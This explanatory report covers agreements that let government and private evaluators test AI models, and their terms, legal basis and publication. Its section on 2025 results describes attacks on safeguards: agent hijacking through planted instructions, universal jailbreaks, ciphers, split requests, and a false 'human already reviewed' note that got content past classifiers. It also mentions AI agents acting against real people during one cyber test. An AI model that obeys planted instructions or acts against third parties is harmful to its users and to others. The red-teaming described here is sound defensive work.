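# Agreements that give outside evaluators access to AI systems: their terms, legal basis and publication

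## What an access arrangement is and who signs one

An access arrangement is an agreement between a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) and one outside evaluator that tests the company's models. The evaluator can be a government institute or a private organisation. Britain's government institute began testing models in November 2023, and the United States government announced its first agreements in August 2024. Other governments, including those of Canada and Australia, have since signed their own agreements, some of which involve little or no testing.

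On 5 May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with the developers Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the agreements. CAISI will evaluate the companies' models before public release and again afterward. Because it is looking for capabilities that affect national security, developers frequently give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers from other agencies may take part and send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By the date of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of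 them on models not yet released.

The unit has changed its name twice. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

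### Why a tester needs an agreement

Anyone can open an account and question a deployed system, which is a model already offered to users, together with its safeguards and the software around it. That is enough for many kinds of research. But safety tests often aim to get past a model's safeguards, and developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to do so. An access agreement gives the tester permission to try.

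Besides permission, a tester needs a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all of its refusals and filters removed, which only the developer can supply. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, an outside tester can't tell whether the model lacks useful knowledge or has it but was blocked from answering by its training or a filter. These cases call for very different precautions, because a model that has the knowledge could reveal it if the safeguards fail. The reduced-safeguard model lets the tester measure what the model can do. The tester can then attack the ordinary version to find out how much effort it takes to reach that capability through the safeguards.

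Inside information also helps with the second of those jobs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's evaluator, has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the two companies with giving the institute the in-depth access that the work required, including details of the safeguards and tools that the public never sees. A tester who knows how a filter works can target its likely weak spots instead of guessing, as an ordinary customer must.

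Pre-release access is access to a model before the developer offers it to the public. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described the process to NPR, the US public radio network, as a cycle of testing and fixing that comes before the decision to release. An evaluator who has to wait for the public launch can find faults only after that decision, and may never get access to a model that the developer keeps for internal use.

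In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, said it was very difficult to make sure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several systems acting together, because each step adds sources of variation. It therefore matters whether an agreement covers the model or the product, since an evaluator with early access to a bare model has not yet tested the product that people will use, and one confined to the product cannot see how the model behaves without its safeguards.

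### Permission, obligation and publicity

Debates about these agreements tend to conflate whether the public body may enter into them, whether the company must comply, and whether the public may know about them. The answers can differ for the same arrangement.

The Associated Press story contrasts AI testing with car safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has the authority to crash-test cars, publishes the results and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. With AI models, an agency may be fully entitled to test, but the company can still refuse, and the public may learn nothing whether or not the company agrees.

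A public body needs a legal basis, which is a legal rule that allows it to act. For a government institute, this includes spending public money on testing or receiving a company's secrets. A private evaluator needs no such rule and can test whatever the developer lets it test. A legal basis does not necessarily include a power to compel others, so a ministry may be entitled to accept a model but have no power to demand one.

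A body has statutory footing when an act of the legislature sets out its existence, duties or powers. The American institute instead came into being after a 2023 presidential executive order, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The executive can reorganize a body it set up without asking the legislature. The institute has since been renamed a center, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by the AP fear that its findings will be less independent, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

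Whether the company must comply depends first on the kind of document it signed. A contract creates duties that a court will enforce. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) records shared intentions and usually creates no such duties. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed by the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), states that it is voluntary and not legally binding, so a court could not make Google keep sharing models under it. The memorandum also does not affect any present or future binding agreements between the two sides. A reader who finds a non-binding MoU on a government website therefore cannot conclude that nothing binding exists, since there could also be a confidentiality contract, for example. Legislation can also impose the duty directly, whatever the company has signed, and the European Union's AI Act is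 the main example.

Whether the public may see an agreement's terms is a separate question from whether it may see the test results. Britain has put the text of several memoranda online. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Associated Press reports that the center that does the American testing has stopped publishing its research.

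### Who has signed what

The first American access agreements were the MoUs that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 under President Biden, which gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's instructions, and a spokesperson told Axios that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST described the three additions of May 2026 only as "agreements", which leaves open whether they are MoUs or something more binding. Meta was not among the signatories, and in June 2026 the White House was publicly pressing it to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*).

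Britain's memoranda are broader, and testing is a small part of them. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about public services, research and economic growth, with one clause on continuing Anthropic's existing research with AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers data centres and the use of AI in government, and on testing it mentions only a possible expansion of the company's partnership with AISI. The Google DeepMind memorandum goes furthest on access and includes "priority technical access" for AISI to the company's most advanced models.

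The dates of these memoranda don't show when testing began. On the day that DSIT published its memorandum with Google DeepMind, the company announced another with AISI, on safety research. AISI had been testing Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). It therefore had access for two years before the memoranda, which suggests that the working terms of testing are found elsewhere.

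In May 2026, Microsoft entered agreements with CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes both agreements as including joint work to test the company's own models. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations, but does not mention access to a Microsoft model.

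Arrangements outside these two countries also differ clearly in whether they give the evaluator a model to test. Japan's AI Safety Institute has signed memoranda of cooperation with two developers. The official summary in Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), a bilingual notice of the Anthropic signing, describes an exchange of information and good practice on evaluation methods. The summary in *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes an exchange of views on evaluation and cybersecurity. Neither summary mentions model access.

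Anthropic's description of its memorandum with Australia goes further than the published text. The memorandum (Australian Government, 2026) is a statement of intent with no legal effect. It sets out plans for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute but has no clause on testing models. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), Anthropic described the deal as including joint safety and security evaluations. The text and the description can both be true if the testing is to be covered by a later, separate document, which the memorandum allows for.

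South Korea comes closer to actual testing. Its science ministry's memorandum with Anthropic provides for work with the country's AI Safety Institute to check how safely the company's models behave in Korean, according to Anthropic (2026). DigitalToday (2026) adds that the cooperation also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and red-teaming them, which means attacking them on purpose to find flaws. The institute's memorandum with OpenAI, signed the same week, covers building evaluation methods suited to Korean language and society. MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) emphasizes high-risk sectors. Bernama's *S. Korea Becomes 4th Country To Forge AI Security Alliance With OpenAI* (2026) lists the United States, Britain and Japan as the other three, but its count does not distinguish agreements that give early access to unreleased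 models from those that provide for an exchange of views.

Singapore's agreement is more preliminary. Its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), will work with Microsoft on a framework for how governments could obtain access to advanced models for safety testing, TechNode Global reported. The work will start with a white paper.

Canada's institute also uses the initials CAISI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister, cites an MoU with the Canadian developer Cohere as an example of the institute's partnerships on safety research and testing. Judging by BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*, the memorandum that Cohere signed with two ministers that year was non-binding and chiefly about using AI in the public service. In April 2026 the AI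 minister said that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Reviewing a company's safety procedures is a recognised kind of evaluation, but it differs from testing a model.

The table gives the date of signature or, failing that, of the announcement.

| Date | Signatories | What the evaluator gets | Source |
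|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI | Major new models, before and after release | NIST |
| 13 February 2025 | UK DSIT and Anthropic | Continued research through AISI | DSIT |
| 21 July 2025 | UK DSIT and OpenAI | Possible expansion of work with AISI | DSIT |
| August 2025 | Canadian government and Cohere | Mainly AI for public services | BetaKit |
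| 29 October 2025 | Japan AISI and Anthropic | Information on evaluation methods | Japan AISI |
| 11 December 2025 | UK DSIT and Google DeepMind | Priority technical access for AISI | DSIT |
| 11 December 2025 | UK AISI and Google DeepMind | Models, data and ideas for joint research | Isaac and Larter |
| 1 April 2026 | Australian government and Anthropic | Technical exchanges | Australian Government |
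| 5 May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Models before and after release | NIST |
| 5 May 2026 | UK AISI and Microsoft | Joint research on testing and safeguards | Microsoft |
| 29 May 2026 | Japan AISI and OpenAI | Exchange of views | Japan AISI |
| June 2026 | Singapore's IMDA and Microsoft | Joint work on a framework for access | TechNode Global |
| 16 June 2026 | Korea AISI and OpenAI | Technical information for evaluation methods | MLex |
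| 17 June 2026 | Korean science ministry and Anthropic | Korean-language safety evaluation | Anthropic |

Private evaluators do not appear in the table because their agreements are between private parties and are seldom formally announced. Google DeepMind names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test its models. A private firm can also work with a government evaluator. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, has had a partnership with the American center since February 2025, and the partnership's first product was a set of 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This partnership is not an access arrangement, because both parties are testers and no developer is giving access to its own models.

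Private agreements are about to multiply. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at a meeting with President Trump in which they voluntarily pledged, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that by early December the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. Each auditor will need its own terms with the company it examines and will negotiate from a weaker position. NPR found that outside evaluators, who work without uniform rules, already face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the developers they assess.

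## What the agreements say, term by term

DSIT has published the full text of its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but NIST announced the American agreements in press releases that paraphrase some terms and leave out others. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied some of the missing detail in September 2025, when they described what they had given government testers and what the testers had found.

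### Purpose

A purpose clause states what the parties want from an arrangement. It has some use even in a non-binding document, because an official can cite it when asking for a particular test, and a company that would rather refuse can point out that the clause doesn't cover that test.

Testing is a minor purpose of the British memoranda. DSIT's memorandum with Anthropic has one clause on AISI, which continues a "research collaboration to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems". The memorandum's other ideas include securing the supply chain for advanced AI and using Anthropic's data on how people use its models. In DSIT's memorandum with OpenAI, the section on risk comes last and lists what the collaboration "may include".

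The longest of the three is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Under it, the company will explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments and try to develop another based on England's national curriculum. The security section provides for joint research and the exchange of technical information, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The company's separate research memorandum with AISI is narrower, and its first two subjects are AI's effect on the economy and the monitoring of models' written reasoning, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

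Testing is much more central to the American agreements. In 2024 NIST described their aim as research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. By May 2026, after the agreements were renegotiated, NIST also listed among their aims a clear government understanding of "the state of international AI competition". That gives evaluators a reason to compare American models with foreign ones, as well as to look for dangers. A study of how chatbots treat lonely users, for example, would be hard to fit under NIST's description, whereas AISI's partnership with Microsoft covers users in sensitive situations.

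### Which models

The next term covers which systems the evaluator may ask to see. NIST said the 2024 agreements covered "major new models". Its announcement does not define "major" or identify who decides. NIST also tied access to the periods before and after public release, which makes the phrase hard to apply to a model that a company uses only in-house. In Britain, Google DeepMind's undertaking covers its "frontier models" but does not define the term, which usually means a company's most advanced models. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda do not identify any models.

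*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Officials must first develop a classified way of measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and then set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it, and a developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. A model with no unusual hacking ability would stay outside the framework even if it could provide detailed information about biological weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the agencies met their August deadline and were discussing next steps.

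Evaluators need no agreement to test a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. AISI has tested open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in this way, and found their hacking ability similar to that of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Depth of access

Evaluators can work at several depths, and the differences between them decide what a test can show.

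The shallowest level of access is the public interface, where the evaluator sees what a customer sees. The next level is a model with reduced safeguards, which the companies call "helpful-only" because it tries to answer whatever a user asks. The evaluator can use this model to measure dangerous knowledge and to judge an attack on the protected product, by comparing the answer the attack obtained with the answer from the unprotected version.

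Access to non-public tools goes further. Developers often run classifiers, which are smaller models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. An outsider attacking a classifier normally learns only whether the attempt was blocked, but a tester who can see the classifier's score can tell whether a change of wording brought the attack closer to success, and can improve it step by step. The last level is access to details of the safeguards, such as design documents and lists of known weaknesses.

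Only one British memorandum, Google DeepMind's, has a term on how deep the access goes. It promises "priority technical access" but defines neither "priority" nor "technical". "Priority" could mean access before the public, before other evaluators or only before other requests. The same memorandum gives British scientists "priority access" to the company's scientific tools, to use rather than examine. In the United States, NIST says developers "frequently provide" models with reduced safeguards, but that remark doesn't show whether the agreements require companies to provide them or only allow it.

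The September 2025 accounts are much more specific. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave AISI for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for safety
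- test conditions in which it had switched off some of its protections

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans abusive accounts, which would otherwise have locked the testers out.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both governments. The company supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that testers could develop an attack on an easier version and then adapt it to harder ones. It shared documents on the design and known weaknesses of its safeguards and on the specific requests that its policy prohibits. It also gave testers direct access to its classifiers' scores.

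Neither company mentions training data, the text a model learns from. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the access included it, but the companies' own lists are better evidence. Access may have deepened since then. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking leading AI companies' internal monitors, which ordinary customers never use.

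### Before and after release

A timing term sets when the evaluator gets a model and for how long. NIST says the 2024 agreements give access to models "prior to and following their public release", but does not say how many days before. The number matters because a tester with three days can run ready-made questions but has little time to develop new attacks or wait for the developer to fix anything.

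The June 2026 executive order requires a framework that would let developers give the government a covered model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. These partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be within the framework. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public release, and the order gives the government no right to delay either release.

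The British memoranda set no dates. AISI has tested models both before and after release, sometimes in the same study. In November 2025 it reported on alignment tests, which look for behaviour the developer did not intend. The tests covered two released Claude models and a "pre-release snapshot" of a third, Opus 4.5. A snapshot is a copy saved during development. The developer may keep training the model afterwards, so results from a snapshot may not hold for the version customers get.

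Some access is not tied to a launch. AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can yield more than a single evaluation before release. That is plausible, since the testers had time to learn the system and check each fix. Open-ended work also suits the developer, because the evaluator has no set date for reporting whether the product is ready.

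### Classified testing and other agencies

Some dangerous capabilities are hard to test in the open, because a good question about weapons design can itself reveal a secret. CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing, but NIST's announcement of them does not say whether the developer installs its model on government computers or the testers reach it remotely, or whether the company's staff may see the results. Under the executive order, agencies share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the agencies to decide how much a company learns about its own model.

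None of the British memoranda has a term on classified testing. OpenAI's memorandum mentions defence and security, but as areas where the government might use AI.

A sharing term determines who else in government may handle the model or see the findings. In the United States, testers from other agencies can take part directly, as the previous section described. The closest British wording is in DSIT's memorandum with OpenAI, which raises the possibility of partnering to "deepen knowledge across government" about models' capabilities and risks. That would allow briefings for other departments, but it falls well short of permitting an intelligence agency to run the model. AISI does work with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's computer security agency, and the two have published jointly on cyber defence.

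The British and American institutes also agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI's blog. When the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, it planned to work closely with its British partner on feedback to the two companies. Later that year, the institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A later memorandum of understanding between the two governments, published by the White House, provides for staff exchanges. It is unknown whether one institute can pass a company's model to the other without asking the company. Anthropic refers to its "respective agreements" with CAISI and AISI, which suggests that each institute relies on its own agreement with the company.

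### Confidentiality and ownership

A confidentiality term lists what the evaluator must keep secret and for how long. The three British memoranda do not have one. DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind has a clause on data, but it deals with privacy law and bars the parties from processing personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. It does not protect trade secrets such as the design of a classifier. Companies have given AISI material of this kind, so a stricter document very probably exists.

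The executive order comes closest to an official list of what these agreements should contain. A developer would give access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model. A limit on use would matter if an agency received a model for testing and then wanted to use it for something else, such as looking for weaknesses in a foreign network. The order leaves the content of each requirement to the framework.

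Intellectual property terms decide who owns what the parties bring and what they make together. The British memoranda have no such terms, although joint testing produces valuable material. Under its agreement with CAISI, Microsoft will help develop shared datasets, frameworks and workflows for testing. Microsoft did not explain in its announcement who may use them afterwards. Attack methods raise the same question. While testing Anthropic's classifiers, government testers built automated systems that gradually improve an attack. An evaluator would want to use such a tool on other companies' models, and the company whose system was tested first might worry about publishing a method that still works on its own models. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique of this general type.

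### Publication rights

A publication right settles who may report the results, when, and with whose consent. It can give the company a veto, time to comment, or a delay while it repairs a fault. None of the three DSIT memoranda has such a term, and NIST's announcements do not mention one. Both parties say the research memorandum between AISI and Google DeepMind provides for joint publications, but their announcements do not explain what happens if AISI wants to publish and the company does not.

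In September 2025, the companies published most of the details. UK AISI issued a short post that referred readers to the companies' accounts, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, did the same in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Neither agency's post describes any vulnerability. A contractual limit on publication could explain this, but so could courtesy.

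### Liability, duration and exit

A liability term sets who pays if something goes wrong, for instance if a tester leaks a model or a test damages someone else's computers. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. The DSIT memoranda have no liability term, and NIST's announcements do not mention liability. A company whose secrets leaked could not rely on the executive order either, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government or its staff. The company would need a contract or some other law.

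Only the Google DeepMind memorandum sets a duration, 36 months from the last signature, so it should lapse around December 2028 if the parties signed at about the time of publication. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda have no end date. NIST has not given one for the American agreements. Their history suggests that how long they last depends more on policy than on a set date, since the government renegotiated the 2024 memoranda less than two years after announcing them.

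Exit terms cover how a party leaves, how much notice it gives and what the evaluator must return or delete. No British memorandum has any. A party to a non-binding document can leave at any time, but the evaluator may still have a reduced-safeguard model on its computers, and only a confidentiality or licence agreement could settle what happens to it.

### Whether anything is binding

The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda use the same words as Google DeepMind's, "voluntary, not legally binding". It is less clear whether the American agreements are binding. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the original memoranda "non-legally binding agreements", but NIST's release does not confirm this. Officials and companies often describe the work as voluntary, which is a weaker claim, because a company can voluntarily sign a binding contract.

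The British memoranda also include terms meant to keep testing separate from government purchasing. DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind has the fullest wording, which provides that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for public contracts. Without such a term, a company might share its models in the hope of winning business, or fear losing business if it stopped. This tension has arisen in the United States, where the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Anthropic still had a renegotiated agreement with CAISI that May, while two lawsuits over the dispute continued.

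### What the access produced in 2025

In July 2025, CAISI's team attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, after early access from OpenAI had helped it understand how the product was built. The team found two new vulnerabilities, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

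AISI's work with OpenAI was slower and more repetitive. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past the safeguards on almost any forbidden request. They repeatedly probed a prototype, waited for OpenAI to strengthen it and tried again, with meetings about once a week. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by retraining classifiers. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it exposed settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. A test of the model alone would have missed these.

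OpenAI reported that, by the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Developing a successful universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. OpenAI also noted that the testers had information and freedoms that criminals lack, and that some of the failures they found would have been much harder to reach without them.

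Both institutes tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. A false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the content could get it past the classifiers entirely, a flaw Anthropic then patched. Other attacks used ciphers or split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces spread across a longer text. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

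These results support the claim that deep access finds faults that matter, but the evidence is limited. The companies chose which faults to describe and gave no success rates apart from the 50% figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much harder the products became to attack. Anthropic also does not say which institute found which weakness.

### A worked example: retesting after an update

Suppose a government evaluator finds an attack that gets forbidden answers out of a released model half the time. The developer updates its classifiers and announces a fix, and the evaluator wants to check whether it works.

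The evaluator's first problem is getting permission to attack the safeguards. It could open an account, since the updated product is on sale, but that wouldn't give it this permission. An agreement that covers "major new models" may not help, because the developer has changed a classifier, not the model. Google DeepMind's undertaking to give AISI access to its "frontier models" has the same weakness, since a classifier is not obviously part of a model. The words "following their public release" are more useful if they mean access for as long as the product is on offer, rather than one round of tests after the launch. None of the published British texts requires a company to tell the evaluator that it has changed anything, and under a non-binding text the company can decline the retest anyway.

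Once it has access, the evaluator repeats the old attack ten times and fails every time. If the attack still worked half the time, ten straight failures would happen only about once in a thousand tries, so the update has clearly had an effect. But if the success rate had dropped only to 5%, ten straight failures would happen about 60% of the time. To rule out a 5% rate with the usual 95% confidence, the evaluator would need 59 failures in a row, assuming the attempts are independent. The developer might well ban an ordinary account before then. The value of the retest therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator may make and whether the developer suspends its bans.

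Even 59 failed attempts would show only that the old attack no longer works. The developer may have blocked its exact wording without fixing the underlying weakness. The evaluator could use the classifier's scores to check whether slightly altered versions come close to passing, and the design documents to see what the developer changed. It would also need to confirm that the version it is testing is the one customers use.

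In spring 2026, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check how well the final set worked because of a configuration problem, which The Decoder placed in the deployed version. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reported that the final update went unverified. A term guaranteeing AISI a working copy of the final version, and enough time to attack it, would have solved this problem.

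The evaluator can tell the developer what it finds, since feedback is a stated aim of the American agreements and was the core of the British work in 2025. CAISI can discuss the result with the agencies in its taskforce, unless classification limits who may see it. Warning customers that a repair has failed might also help attackers, and a confidentiality or publication term could forbid the warning or delay it until the developer tries again. AISI told the public that it had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards and could not confirm that the final repair worked.

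## The legal basis in the United States

Federal law gives NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, wide authority to sign agreements with AI companies but no power to make a company sign one. Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes for other kinds of measurement and research, before any government tested chatbots. The executive order of June 2026 set up a second route for government testing, also without the power to compel companies to take part. Several bills would change the law, some by establishing CAISI in statute and others by imposing duties on developers.

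### Authority to sign

Section 272 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code lets NIST make contracts, research arrangements, grants and "other transactions" on whatever terms it considers appropriate. An "other transaction" is a deal that falls outside the government's standard categories and is therefore exempt from many of the rules on purchasing and grants. Congress added that phrase, and the freedom over terms, in 2022. NIST may also develop methods for testing systems, study computer systems and advise government and industry on technical problems. Finally, it may carry out any similar activity that its director thinks appropriate, and this wording is easily broad enough to cover testing a model with its developer's consent.

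Congress added a section on AI, 278h-1, to NIST's statutes at the start of 2021. Most of it concerns voluntary standards, but it also allows NIST's director to support research on benchmarks, auditing methods and how well AI systems withstand attack. A 2022 amendment allows the director to set up testbeds with companies and other agencies to study what makes AI systems fail or leaves them open to attack. This amendment is the closest any of NIST's statutes comes to describing CAISI's work, but it does not mention unreleased models, weapons or classified testing.

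The AI section authorised spending of $64 million in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, and nothing after that. Congress can still appropriate money without a current authorisation. It did so for the center in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

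Section 3710a covers cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which federal laboratories use for joint research with companies, universities and other outsiders. Under the U.S. Code's definition, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment, facilities or intellectual property but cannot pay the outside party. The outside party can contribute any of these as well as money. The work must be a specified research or development effort that fits the laboratory's mission. A contract to buy something for the government does not qualify.

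The CRADA law also sets some terms of the agreement. If government staff make an invention under the agreement, the laboratory must offer the company the option of an exclusive licence to it in an agreed field, and the government keeps a free licence for its own use. The head of the department can reserve 30 days to reject or change an agreement. The law leaves agencies' other powers intact, so NIST can use section 272 instead.

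None of the three sections mentions CAISI or its predecessor. The center "lacks a formal authorization from Congress", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, and relies on powers that Congress gave to NIST. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the Biden order that had led to the center's creation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. NIST's own powers did not depend on that order, which helps explain how the center survived. This arrangement also leaves the center exposed to whatever the executive decides to do with it.

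The three sections also give NIST no power to demand a model. They authorise it to assist, cooperate, support and study. Under section 272, when a company helps NIST develop voluntary cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure, no public body may use the information it shares to regulate that company. That protection covers only the standards programme, so a developer that gives CAISI a model can't assume that it applies and would have to negotiate a similar promise.

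### Whether the agreements are contracts

No published document establishes whether the company agreements are CRADAs, other contracts or non-binding memoranda. Official statements sometimes call them "MoUs" and sometimes "agreements", but neither label determines their legal form. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that has analysed the June order, describes CAISI's arrangements as "voluntary agreements", which also leaves the question open. The Congressional Research Service quoted the 2024 terms in July 2026 without stating the agreements' legal form.

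The legal basis may also be a mix of instruments, with an MoU recording the general promise of early access and a CRADA or nondisclosure agreement governing how models and secrets are handled.

Whether an agreement is binding matters most when a company changes its mind. A developer that has shared its last four models with CAISI could withhold the fifth under a non-binding MoU. Under a contract, the government could claim a breach if the text required the company to supply each major model, but not if it only described how testing works when the company chooses to take part. Even then, the CRADA statute sets no fine for breaking an agreement, so the consequences would depend on what the parties wrote. If the contract let either side leave on 30 days' notice, the developer would risk little by refusing.

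The type of agreement would also affect who owns testing tools. Government testers have built automated attacks while working on companies' safeguards, and some of these attacks might be patentable. If the testers invented one under a CRADA, the company whose model they attacked could take an exclusive licence in the agreed field. The government could still use the tool, including on other developers' models, but a private evaluator might need the company's permission. An MoU would leave these questions to ordinary patent and copyright law.

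The CRADA law forbids disclosure of a partner's trade secrets, whereas a company with only an MoU would rely on more general laws. An administration can drop a statement of intent at will, or rewrite it if the company agrees, but whether it can end a contract early depends on its exit terms.

A CRADA also fits part of CAISI's work poorly. The statute requires a specified research effort. NIST described the 2024 agreements as research collaborations, which fits that requirement well, but routine checks on every new model before launch look more like inspection. NIST could avoid this problem by using its power to make "other transactions", which has no such requirement.

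### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the June order, Executive Order 14409, less than two weeks after declining to sign a very similar draft. The main change was to the early access period, which Davis Wright Tremaine says fell from 90 days to 30.

Section 3 of the order gave three officials 60 days to build a testing scheme: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the homeland security secretary acting through the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the White House text does not mention CAISI. The order put an intelligence agency in charge of the central decision, although the government's main civilian testers work at CAISI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to play a meaningful part because so much of the expertise is there.

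The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training models to pass them and keeps attack methods from spreading. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, points out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will qualify. Outsiders also cannot comment on the criteria, although they usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

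The voluntary framework provides an access period of up to 30 days and also lets a developer help choose the trusted partners who receive the model next. This choice matters commercially because companies chosen as partners can use the strongest models before their rivals.

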